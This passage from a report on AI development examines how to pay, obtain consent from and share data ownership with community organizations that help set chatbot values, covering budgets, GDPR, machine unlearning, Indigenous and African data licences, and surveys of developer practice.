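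Even that is more than a living wage in parts of rural India. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Bhadohi, Uttar Pradesh, India* (2025) puts the living wage in one rural area at 14,509 rupees a month, or about 70 rupees an hour for a 48-hour week. But data work rarely fills a week. By July 2026 Karya had signed up over 200,000 workers and paid $4.42 million in wages, an average of about $22 each, though many may have done little or no work.

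Estimates of how much this raises workers' incomes vary widely. Karya calculates that its work raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, based on what they said they had earned before. The Mulago Foundation's *Karya*, a profile by one of Karya's funders, puts the gain at about $21 on a household income of $400, or 5%. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The gap could arise because the same payment is a larger share of one person's income than of a household's, but MIT Solve's *Karya*, the organization's application for a prize, describes the 25.8% as a rise in household income too.

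An intermediary's good reputation doesn't guarantee good pay. The outsourcing company Sama marketed itself as an ethical employer, but TIME found that some of the Kenyans it employed to work on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.

*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a project that recruited through an existing network of activists. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries helped develop a way of labelling news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The researchers wanted a dataset for possible journalism tools, not for a chatbot's values. They didn't pay participants for the introductory workshop, but later paid them $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, or $100 if they also led a discussion group. The 28 people who went on to label articles on their own each received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five. Someone who labelled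 one article therefore earned $40, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most $3.17 per article. The researchers accepted this because they didn't want to reward only quantity, and because reading about murders is harder for some people than for others.

Crowdwork platforms set lower rates than most of these projects. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* gives a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Prolific checks the minimum against the median time people take, so a researcher can't get round it by underestimating a task's length. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* gives the same minimum and recommends $10.

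British public bodies recommend far more. The Medical Research Council's *Guidance on payment for public partners* sets £27.50 an hour (about $36) for taking part in a focus group or interview, £165 for a full day with preparation, and £5 towards internet costs for an online meeting. UCLH BRC's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research* reports that the NIHR, the main British funder of health research, has raised its rates by 10%, to between £13.80 and £495 depending on the task. The Scottish Government's *Research* guidance counts preparation as paid time and treats the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate based on the cost of living, as a minimum rather than a starting point. Community organizations have their own expectations. The *Participation Payments Policy* (2026) of NSUN, a British mental health network, offers £100 for an interview or focus group. A developer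 that offers such a group $12 an hour may seem to undervalue its members.

### What these payments leave out

One researcher told Kim and colleagues that participants, an organization's staff and the organization itself all need to be paid, because somebody has to coordinate the work. Another said there was little money for maintaining a system once a project had built it. Mushkani also counts training, facilitation and translation as costs, and warns that without continued support only people with time and expertise can take part.

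Samiksha's pilot needed coordinators to train the workers and check their questions. The feminicide project needed live interpreters for its first workshop, which was held in three languages. The project's universities had no good system for paying people abroad, so some payments arrived late and researchers had to advance the money themselves.

Intermediaries also take a share. Prolific adds a 42.857% fee to what a company pays participants, so it receives $30 of every $100 the company spends. According to the Mulago Foundation, Karya, a nonprofit, also keeps about 30% of the value of its contracts and hopes to reduce this to 20%. A nonprofit intermediary is therefore not necessarily cheaper than a commercial one. But Karya also trains people with little digital experience, and it spends about $4.20 to recruit each worker.

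Even careful budgets can omit such costs. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes an experiment in which 750 people from Prolific would each spend an hour in an online discussion, and estimates the total cost at $11,000 to $15,000. The listed items don't include Prolific's fee, which would add $3,000 to $3,750 even at the lower rate for universities.

### A budget for 500 participants

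Suppose a company wants 500 people to spend two hours each comparing a chatbot's answers. It could recruit them through a crowdwork platform, a representative panel, or 20 community organizations that each bring 25 members to a session. The budget below assumes that the company's own staff cost $50 an hour and that a pound is worth $1.30.

The rate for the organizations' time comes from a university's *Rewards recognition policy*, which cites a guide that recommends paying charities at least £100 an hour for helping researchers reach their members. The rate for session leaders comes from the feminicide project.

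| Cost | Sourced or assumed | Crowdwork | Representative panel | 20 organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants: 500 people × 2 hours × $12 | Rate sourced, hours assumed | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Platform fee of 42.857% | Sourced | $5,143 | $5,143 | $0 |
| Organizations: 20 hours each at $130 | Rate sourced, hours assumed | $0 | $0 | $52,000 |
| Session leaders: 40 at $100 | Rate sourced, number assumed | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
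| Translation: 5 organizations at $1,000 | Assumed | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Travel: $10 per person | Assumed | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Company staff, including training and ethics review: 40, 60 and 400 hours | Assumed | $2,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Upkeep for a year: four two-hour calls with each organization | Organizations' rate sourced, rest assumed | $0 | $0 | $28,800 |
| **Total** | | **$19,143** | **$20,143** | **$126,800** |
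| **Per participant** | | **$38** | **$40** | **$254** |

Working through the organizations costs more than six times as much as crowdwork, even though participants earn the same. Participant pay makes up 63% of the crowdwork budget but only 9% of the organizations' budget, so a project that uses organizations and reports only participant pay leaves out most of its cost.

The result depends heavily on the assumed hours. If each organization needed ten hours before and during the session instead of 20, the total would fall to $100,800. The result also depends on what the company pays participants. At STELA's rate of $75 an hour, crowdwork would cost about $109,000 and working through the organizations about $190,000, which is less than twice as much.

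If the organizations worked for free, as they did in Samiksha's pilot, the company would pay $54,000. The organizations would still spend 560 hours of staff time, worth $72,800 at the recommended rate, so the company's saving would come out of their budgets.

The representative panel is cheap because Prolific charges nothing extra for a representative sample, but the sample includes only people who have signed up to Prolific. A lottery that reached people at home would cost much more, and a platform may not have 500 members of a small community, however much a project pays. Participants may also want more than $12 an hour for a two-hour task, since Prolific cites research in which most people expected a higher hourly rate for longer studies.

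Organizations are an even more expensive way to measure opinion than they look. In the earlier example, 500 members of 20 organizations provided as much information as 147 people chosen independently, so the company would pay about $860 for each independent opinion. This is hard to justify unless the organizations reach people whom platforms miss or contribute knowledge that ratings can't capture.

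### How long projects take, and what lasts

Samiksha's pilot took about three months, from June to August 2025. STELA took longer. The recruitment company started looking for participants in November 2022, the sessions ran from December 2022 to March 2023, and the paper came out in March 2024. Between March 2023 and March 2024, Anthropic released three generations of Claude. The feminicide project took most of a year, from December 2024 to October 2025, partly because the researchers left time between workshops to redesign them.

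Leading developers release new or updated models every few months. A survey on a platform can finish in days, but a project that has to find organizations, earn their trust and translate its materials may not report its findings until after the developer has replaced the model it studied.

Ratings of a particular model's answers go out of date fastest. A comparison between two old answers can still help train a reward model, but it is less informative about a new model whose answers resemble neither.

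Questions stay useful for longer because a developer can reuse them to test each new model. *UPDESH* (2025), a paper on training data for Indian languages, describes 4,399 questions on health, education, finance and law, which the researchers collected by repeating Samiksha's method. They used the questions to test successive versions of a model, making 91,982 head-to-head comparisons in total.

In Samiksha's pilot, writing the 810 questions, which can be reused, cost 8,100 rupees. Judging three models' answers to them cost 12 times as much, if each judgment was made once. Adding a fourth model would take 810 ratings of its answers and 2,430 comparisons with the other three, for another 64,800 rupees. A developer with a small budget could therefore pay a community to write questions once and to judge only the most important answers each time the model changes.

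An organization's guidance on what makes a good answer, such as asking for missing details before giving medical advice, could stay useful through many model releases. But local facts can change between releases, as when a helpline changes its number or a government closes a benefit scheme. The follow-up calls in the budget would let an organization report such changes, and a developer that keeps up the relationship wouldn't have to start again with introductions. The Collective Intelligence Project also concluded from Samiksha that expanding this kind of work requires real relationships with local organizations, not just purchases of labelled data.

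### The dispute over paying individuals

The usual argument for paying people is that their judgments take time and are valuable to a company. *Reimagining Data Work* adds that a project relying on goodwill favours people with time to spare. It can also reinforce a culture of self-sacrifice among human rights activists, especially women who already combine jobs with care work.

The main objection is that money can pressure poor people into accepting things they would otherwise refuse. Karya's application to MIT Solve puts the average income of the people it serves at $156 a year before they join. At that income, $150 for a two-hour focus group would be nearly a year's earnings. People might agree to read abuse that upsets them or, hoping to be invited back, give the answers they think the company wants, which would also spoil the data.

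Paying very little is a poor solution because participants would face the same upsetting material for less money. It is better to pay people for their time, whatever they answer, and let them skip questions without losing pay. In STELA's survey, all questions about sample conversations were optional. Samiksha's workers could skip topics, but they earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote, so someone who avoided reproductive health could lose money unless they wrote more on another topic.

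Payment can also leave poor participants worse off. The MRC warns in *Payment for public partners* that people in Britain who receive state benefits should tell the job centre about paid activities and may need permission. It added new advice for them in February 2026. A project should explain such rules before anyone accepts money, and let people take part unpaid.

International projects have to decide whether equal pay means the same number of dollars or the same buying power. The feminicide project paid the same amounts everywhere, but its researchers were still unsure whether this was fair. They considered asking participants to help set the rates but decided against it because budgets and payment systems were fairly inflexible. In a survey afterwards, participants said they would also value training, mentorship and public recognition.

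### Paying organizations, or a shared fund

If a developer pays only individuals, the organization has to cover its own staff time. Small organizations may then have to refuse, and the developer would hear mostly from those with other income. But an organization that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to criticize that developer. In the budget above, each organization would receive $3,640 over the year. That is less than 0.4% of income for a charity with $1 million a year, but more than a third for an association with $10,000.

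A developer could reduce the risk by fixing the fee in advance, paying it regardless of what the organization concludes, and promising in the contract not to restrict public criticism. A foundation could also collect money from several developers and pay the organizations itself. Organizations would still have some incentive to be agreeable, because access to a famous company can be valuable even without money. Some of the researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that partners gained legitimacy with governments, as well as funding, from their projects.

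A developer could instead pay into a fund that benefits the whole community. A language association might spend the money on children's books or recordings of older speakers. This puts less pressure on any one person to take part, and it makes sense when people contribute something they hold in common, such as traditional stories. It is less suitable for work like rating chatbot answers for two hours, because the person who did the work might get nothing. Whoever controls the fund also gains power, which could lead to the elite capture that Mansuri and Rao found in development projects.

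A developer could combine these kinds of payment by paying members for their hours, paying the organization for its staff, and putting money into a fund if it reuses the data. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes recording the terms of payment so that they still apply when someone reuses a contribution. It notes that the published materials on the Montréal public-space project describe no such lasting terms. Whether a community has a right to later income depends on who owns the data.

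### Working with organizations that have little time

More money doesn't always give an organization more capacity. The healthcare organizations in Samiksha's pilot had only a few hours to spare, but the pilot needed 4,860 judgments, counting one for each answer and each pair. At three minutes each, these would have taken 243 hours, or about 49 hours for each of the five organizations. A small charity may have only one person with the right knowledge, and that person can't stop seeing patients for more than a week to judge answers.

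Samiksha's partners therefore asked the organizations only for advice and left the writing and judging to paid data workers. For later stages, Hamna and colleagues planned to have organizations review topics, questions and criteria, and recommend experts for paid work. An "anchor" organization with more time and staff could bring in others from its network and check the project closely. Hamna and colleagues also planned to start paying organizations, but the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't say whether this happened in its account of the larger version.

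*Participatory AI* (2025) similarly recommends matching the amount of participation to what an organization can manage. Where workshops are too expensive, for instance, farmers could share data for adapting a model to their needs, or teachers could upload material and describe how they use AI tools. The feminicide project let individuals choose how much to do. About 45 people attended the later workshops, and 28 of them later labeled articles.

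The weakness of Samiksha's division of labour was that the paid workers were not recruited through the organizations. An organization could invite its own members to do the paid work and leave the training and payments to a body such as Karya, which already typically recruits through local nonprofits or governments. This would take a few hours of staff time rather than weeks. The organization's leaders would have some influence over who heard about the work, so the invitation should go to every member.

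Dividing the work also makes it much cheaper. If the company in the budget consulted each of the 20 organizations for four hours and hired 500 crowdworkers to do the judging, it would pay the organizations $10,400, spend $4,000 on 80 extra hours of its own staff time, and pay $19,143 for the crowdwork. The total, about $33,500, is roughly a quarter of the cost of recruiting everyone through the organizations. The company would get the organizations' advice on what to ask and what to look for, but it wouldn't learn how their members judge the answers.

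## Who consents, and who owns what is gathered?

In a hypothetical case, the leaders of a church with 300 members agree to help an AI developer decide how a chatbot should answer questions about faith, divorce and abortion. Sixty members compare pairs of answers and discuss them at two recorded meetings. Another member, Ruth, takes no part and objects to the whole project because she doesn't want an AI company to learn what her church thinks.

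All 60 participants have consented, but their answers also reveal something about Ruth. If 57 of them oppose abortion, anyone who knows that she belongs to the church can guess her view. Individual consent can't prevent this, because each person consents only for themselves while the data describe the group. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, argues that individual data rights are too limited, partly because technology companies can make inferences about groups. New Zealand's Privacy Act recognizes no collective right to privacy.

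The best-known case of such harm comes from genetics. Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the work on origins contradicted the tribe's own account. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

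Group consent has the opposite weakness, because leaders can agree to something a member would refuse. When researchers gathered texts for *Kencorpus* (2022), a collection of Kenyan language data, school managers signed the consent forms on behalf of their groups. That may be tolerable for a story competition, but it would be much more serious if the pupils were stating their religious beliefs.

### What Ruth can and can't stop

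If Ruth had taken part and then changed her mind, the project should remove her answers regardless of what the leaders signed. If another member mentioned her divorce at a recorded meeting, the project should remove that too, because the information is about her. But giving her a veto over whether the developer learns that most participants oppose abortion would let one person keep 60 others from being heard.

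She can fairly ask the project to describe its results accurately. The developer should learn that 57 of 60 volunteers held a view, not that "the church" holds it, and it doesn't need to know the church's name. The project could also record that some members objected to taking part at all.

The leaders' consent would then cover the church's name, premises, mailing list and archives, and each member's consent would cover their own words and judgments. Some material needs both kinds of consent. Smart and colleagues note that some communities have their own ideas of language ownership, which can cover the whole language and every use of it, so one speaker's permission may not be enough to record a traditional story.

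Members may find it hard to refuse a request from their pastor, so they should give or withhold consent through someone outside the church, and church leaders should never see the list of who agreed. Members' choices are easier to keep private if they rate answers at home, since everyone can see who comes to a meeting.

### What the law lets people control

The *Terms of use* of the Archive of Pittsburgh Language and Speech define audio, transcripts, annotations and metadata separately. An agreement about gathering values should do the same, because the law protects some of what a project gathers much better than the rest.

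| What the project gathers | What the law usually protects | What a contract can add |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | The voice, as personal data, and the recording, through copyright or similar rights | Limits on copying, voice cloning and training |
| Transcripts | Personal data if someone can identify the speaker, and sometimes the wording | Removal of names and stories about other people |
| Votes | Personal data if linked to a voter, but nobody owns a total | A ban on publishing individual votes |
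| Preference labels | Personal data if linked to a rater, and in the EU sometimes the database as a whole | Limits on training, reuse and resale |
| Finished rules | At most the exact wording | Secrecy before publication, or credit afterwards |

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If the Second Life Project publishes its rule that people on parole should speak to a lawyer before a parole officer, any developer can put the rule in its own words and use it for free. Anthropic dedicated Claude's January 2026 constitution to the public domain, so developers can copy even its wording. A recording is easier to control, because a developer needs the file to use it.

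A community that wants something in return for a rule has to negotiate before publishing it. Many communities would rather give the rule away. A disability charity, for example, gains if every chatbot follows its advice, so charging for the advice or restricting it would defeat the purpose. The charity has much more reason to restrict access to its members' individual votes and discussions.

Even where copyright applies, it may not stop a developer from training on the material. EU law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. In June 2025 two US judges held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. A contract can generally forbid uses that copyright law would allow, but it binds only those who sign it.

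### European law on religious and political opinions

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health, sexual orientation or certain other traits. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this ban also covers data that reveal such a trait only indirectly. A member's choice between two answers about abortion could therefore be covered if someone can link it to the member.

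The most relevant exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely and for specified purposes. "To improve AI" would probably be too vague a purpose. Another exception lets religious, political and similar nonprofits process data about their members, former members and regular contacts, but not disclose it to outsiders without those people's consent. The church's leaders therefore can't give the developer its membership list, or members' answers, on their own authority.

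A church that organizes data collection for a developer could also become legally responsible for how the project handles the data. In 2018 the same court held the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland jointly responsible for notes their members took while preaching door to door, whether or not the organization had access to them.

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so a developer might want to remove names early. But in a church of 300, a remark about raising a deaf child may identify the speaker even without a name. Anonymity also conflicts with withdrawal, because nobody can delete a member's answers without knowing which ones they are. The project could give each participant a code and have a trusted outsider keep the list matching names to codes until a published date, then destroy it. Until then, the answers would still count as personal data.

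In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets unintentionally. This change would not cover a project that asks people about their values, because such a project collects sensitive data on purpose.

### Withdrawing before and after training

Before training, a developer can delete a member's recording, transcript and labels, including backups, unless it has already published them. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) promises contributors "full revocability rights" but also asks them to consent to open-source distribution. The lab can stop distributing a recording, but it can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

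Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The EU's data protection authorities said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If the training was unlawful, a regulator could order the company to delete the data or even the model.

Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult because that influence isn't stored in any one place. A member's choices reach the language model through the reward model's scores for a huge number of answers. If each of the 60 participants made 100 comparisons and the developer had 300,000 in total, the church would have supplied 2% of the data and each member about 0.03%. Deleting a member's 100 comparisons from the file after training would not change the model.

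The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the church's data. Preference data usually enter after pre-training, the most expensive stage, so the developer could start from a copy of the model saved before it used those data instead of starting from scratch. But the developer would also have to retrain any later model that learned from the original model's answers.

Researchers have looked for machine unlearning methods, which remove data's influence from a model with less computation than retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. This method suits reward models better than a single large language model. A developer could train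 a reward model for each organization and average their scores, then drop the church's reward model if the church withdrew. The developer would still have to retrain the language model that had been trained using the old average.

Other methods adjust the finished model to make it forget. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested several on facts about 200 invented authors, which let the researchers compare each result with a model that had never read about them. None of the methods produced a model that behaved like that one.

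Forgetting can also be superficial. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models that still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised that figure to 83%.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) had better results. The researchers applied an unlearning method to a model, partly scrambled a copy of it, and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned version. On language and arithmetic tasks, the copy was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the computing power that retraining required, which is not a large saving.

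In these experiments, the researchers could also ask the model a question and check whether it still gave the answer. A values project can't use a question to check whether one church member's choices still make a chatbot slightly more cautious about divorce. A developer can promise to delete Ruth's answers if she withdraws by a given date, and to leave them out of future training if she withdraws later, but it shouldn't promise to remove their influence from a model already in use.

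Written rules are easier to withdraw if the chatbot reads them each time it answers, as in Community Models. A model trained on a rule may keep following it after the written rule is deleted.

### Te Hiku Media: guardianship instead of ownership

Most working models of community control concern language data rather than values. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has one of the most developed models. It holds thousands of hours of archived recordings and has built a speech recognition tool and a synthetic Māori voice.

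Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains that the organization considers itself the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of the recordings, not their owner. Under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, it manages data and the tools built from them according to Māori custom, and any benefit goes back to the source of the data. It does not release Māori data openly and considers each request for access. It says most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so free release would mainly help others.

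Te Hiku Media sets different terms for different tools. Papa Reo lets outside software process Māori speech. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever submits data remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. With Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of what users share. It may train its models on their recordings, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and support the language.

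According to Kukutai, anyone who wants access to Papa Reo must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech. Government has also adopted the approach. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the Kaitiakitanga Licence the default for a public innovation lab's Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, and embeds the terms in the files so they don't get lost.

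A church could adapt the Papa Reo arrangement by having a small reward model trained on its members' judgments. The church would keep the judgments and let the developer send answers to the reward model for scoring. If the developer broke the agreement, the church could cut off access. The developer could still save the scores and use them to train an imitation of the reward model, so the contract would have to forbid that, much as Te Hiku forbids using its service to build collections of Māori data.

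Te Hiku describes its licence as a work in progress that it will change as it sees fit. This gives Te Hiku flexibility as guardian, but a developer about to spend money on training would want fixed terms. The arrangement also depends on trust that Te Hiku has built over 30 years, and an organization that first meets its members through an AI project would not have that trust.

### Howard University and Google

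In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Heldreth (2023) announced that Google would work with Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, to collect African American English speech. Howard would own the recordings and decide who could license them.

The researchers held events in several cities where local Black panelists discussed technology and AI, then invited the audience to contribute recordings for three weeks. According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), more than 530 people in 32 states took part and earned up to $599 each. Howard University released the 600 hours of speech in June 2025, at first only to researchers at historically Black institutions. These institutions apply for access for specific projects. Howard also wrote newsletters for participants and guidelines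 for institutions that use the recordings.

Google can use the recordings to improve its own products. Howard's ownership therefore restricts Google's competitors more than Google, the company best placed to profit from the recordings. The public announcements include no end date for Google's use and no information about what happens to a trained model if a speaker withdraws, though the contract may cover both.

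African American English speakers also did not elect Howard to represent them. But because Howard owns the recordings, Google can't freely sell or share them, a protection most speakers don't have. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech recognition research, found community consent and shared governance underdeveloped across the field.

The useful part of this model for values data is that the organization licenses the data to the developer instead of handing them over. But giving one company a head start makes more sense when that company has paid for recordings than when the organization wants all chatbots to treat its members well.

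### Principles for Indigenous data

OCAP, which First Nations in Canada developed in 1998 for health surveys, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A community collectively owns information about itself, just as a person owns their personal information. It controls research from planning to publication and has access to data about itself wherever the data are held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce. The First Nations Information Governance Centre has registered OCAP as a trademark, partly to stop others from misusing the name. Each First Nation decides for itself how to apply the principles.

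The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are broader:

- Collective benefit: data should help Indigenous peoples develop, govern themselves and achieve fair outcomes.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern data about their people, lands and resources.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how they support the community, including its skills and languages.
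- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including future uses.

The Alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, a set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset of members' votes on abortion could meet every FAIR principle and still harm the people who voted.

Neither set of principles is a contract or a law. They draw much of their force from Indigenous peoples' rights as nations, including those set out in treaties and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024) points out that even the declaration creates no direct means of enforcement. A church or patients' group has no comparable claim to sovereignty over its members' data, and Ruth might reasonably resent such a claim. The group can still adopt the practical rules, such as holding the data itself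 and approving future uses.

### African community licences

Researchers in Africa have written licences that charge better-resourced users more. One of them, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), launched in September 2024. *NOODL*, by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that helped write the licence, reports that it was first used in 2025, at Maseno University in Kenya. It covers recordings of Dholuo, a language with about 5 million speakers. The people who helped create the collection chose the licence at workshops.

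Under the NOODL licence, users in developing countries can use and adapt the data for free, but they must share adapted versions on the same terms and keep them within developing countries. Users elsewhere must first pay royalties or provide another benefit, such as computing power or training. The dataset's provider defines this benefit (Tarkowski 2026, *NOODL*). The requirement is meant to make developers deal with the community instead of simply downloading its data.

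CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* explains that a user's rights end automatically if they break the terms, but they can regain them by correcting the violation within 30 days. The licence is irrevocable for users in developing countries who comply, so a community can't later withdraw its permission from them. A separate "split sheet" records who contributed and what share each person should get.

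"Developing" covers every country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, so even Chinese AI companies owe nothing, as Tarkowski points out. CIPIT describes commercial use as limited, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on it in the legal text.

The Esethu License, which NOODL partly inspired, favors African commercial users. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, applied it to ten hours of speech from eight speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language. Anyone may use the recordings for research. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, unless they have their headquarters in Africa or their largest shareholders are African. All proceeds must pay for more isiXhosa data or, if the partners agree, data in other African languages.

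Rajab and colleagues project that these fees could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% each quarter. At that rate, a year's income would be about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price. The projection must rely on something else, such as more customers or much cheaper recording.

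The published extracts of the commercial agreement also give the speakers no vote. The proceeds go to one of the two partners, and the paper calls the curators stewards of the data. This arrangement may work well, but it gives the community benefits more than control.

Licences like these can also make data harder to combine. If two datasets each require adapted versions to carry their own licence, a merged dataset cannot satisfy both. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines such conflicts among African language collections and offers a checklist for researchers to use before they start annotating. A developer with data from 20 organizations would face the same problem if each had written its own terms.

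Dividing data users by geography works poorly for data about values. Language communities fear that a rich company will build a product from their speech before they can. A church is more likely to worry about who learns its members' beliefs, which a local start-up could misuse as easily as Google could. Values also change faster than a language does, so an irrevocable licence is riskier for votes on values than for speech recordings.

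### Terms for an agreement

The church's agreement with the developer could adapt terms from these models. The table's entries from Mushkani are clauses proposed for cities that buy AI systems for public spaces.

| Clause | What the church could ask for | Closest existing term |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use only to train and test answers about faith and family, never to profile believers | Te Hiku's list of banned uses |
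| Reuse | New permission for each additional product | Howard's approval of specific projects |
| Resale | No transfer to other developers, including a company that buys this one | Howard's control of licensing |
| Term | Two years, then deletion unless participants vote to renew | Sunset clauses in Mushkani |
| Audit | Yearly checks of storage, training files and deletions by an outsider | Audit clauses in Mushkani |
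| Benefit-sharing | A benefit that participants choose, delivered before training | NOODL's benefit before use |
| Exit | Withdrawal by any participant or the whole church, with their data left out of all later training | The African Languages Lab's right to revoke |

The purpose clause should mention synthetic data, because otherwise a developer could have a model write thousands of examples in the style of the members' answers and treat them as its own. The resale clause should cover the data files and anything made from them, including reward models. Neither clause should stop the developer from publishing general rules that participants have agreed to share.

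For the audits, the developer could give the auditor a list of the files it used, with a digital fingerprint of each, so the auditor could check whether a deleted file had been used again. This would catch careless reuse but not a company that kept a secret copy.

NOODL allows 30 days to correct a violation, which would be enough to add a missing credit but of little use if a developer had already trained a model on data it should have deleted. The church would also struggle to prove how much money it had lost, so the contract should fix a payment for each serious breach. It should also let participants enforce the promises about their own data, in case the church's leaders don't want to upset the company. None of this helps much if the church can't afford a lawyer, so an association of churches might be better placed to sign.

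### What has been enforced

No court appears to have enforced the Kaitiakitanga Licence, NOODL or the Esethu License against an AI developer. Tarkowski considers it an open question whether communities can enforce NOODL's benefit-sharing, a task that requires them to monitor how others use the data. In New Zealand, some communities attach digital labels to cultural records to explain how others should treat the records, but Kukutai notes that the labels have no legal force.

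Licences that set conditions on use can be enforced. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court ruled that the owner of openly licensed software can sue for copyright infringement when a user ignores the licence's conditions. The ruling helps a community that has gathered recordings much more than one that has gathered votes, because votes may not be protected by copyright.

Regulators have gone further than private parties. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. An authority can therefore make a company give up a trained model as well as the data. But Everalbum was a small company accused of misleading its users, and a community would first have to persuade a regulator to act.

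In practice, communities have mostly protected their data by keeping it. Te Hiku and Howard can turn away a user they distrust because they have the files. Others have released nothing. Rajab and colleagues report that a project in Namibia translated more than 5,000 sentences of Oshiwambo into English but did not publish them, because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who created them. Withholding them prevented exploitation, but also kept them from anyone who might have built a translation tool for Oshiwambo speakers.

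## Do AI developers act on what organizations tell them?

A church can use a contract to stop a developer from misusing its data, but not to make the developer take its advice. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have asked nonprofits, academics and religious thinkers for a great deal of advice, but they have published little that would let an outsider check whether any of it influenced a model.

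### How much participants can decide

Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed 80 research articles on participatory AI, distinguish four levels of participation according to how much participants can decide.

| Level | What participants do | A project that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | React to a system whose main design the developer has settled | STELA, in which focus groups discussed a chatbot's answers |
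| Include | Supply preferences or values that the developer builds in | The 2023 vote on principles that Anthropic used to train a model |
| Collaborate | Help decide what the system does and how | Botender, in which Discord communities agreed on changes to a shared bot |
| Own | Control the project, including whether it goes ahead | Te Hiku Media's speech tools |

Most projects belong in the first two rows. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) note in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* that participants had no power over a project's core objectives in most of the 80 articles. They cite a second review, by Corbett and colleagues, which found much the same using the Ladder of Citizen Participation, a 1969 scale running from manipulation to citizen control. Mushkani's atlas looks more encouraging, with 39 community-led projects, but it included only projects where participants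 had documented influence.

A low level is sometimes enough. A helpline that wants to report one dangerous answer only needs someone to listen and fix it. The level matters more when people disagree about what a good answer is, because whoever has the final say settles the disagreement.

### Official guidance and company practice

Both reviews covered academic research, where teams don't have to sell what they make. To see what companies do, Kallina and colleagues first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organizations recommended involving outsiders as a way to share decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed ten of them.

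The practitioners' most common reason for involving people was to understand what those people needed (58%), and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give people affected by the system a say in it. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved them.

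Kallina and colleagues found no sign that developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. That test was weak for the general public, since only about five respondents had involved the public.

Companies also tended to consult outsiders late, most often through prototype trials and usability tests, when the main decisions had already been made. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or others it would affect. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the damage to the company's reputation. Nearly half said it was hard to get colleagues to act on the findings.

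These results provide little evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular. The survey covered many industries, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, which could not filter directly for AI practitioners. The interviewees had volunteered and seemed unusually interested in involving people, which may have made them quicker to notice resistance.

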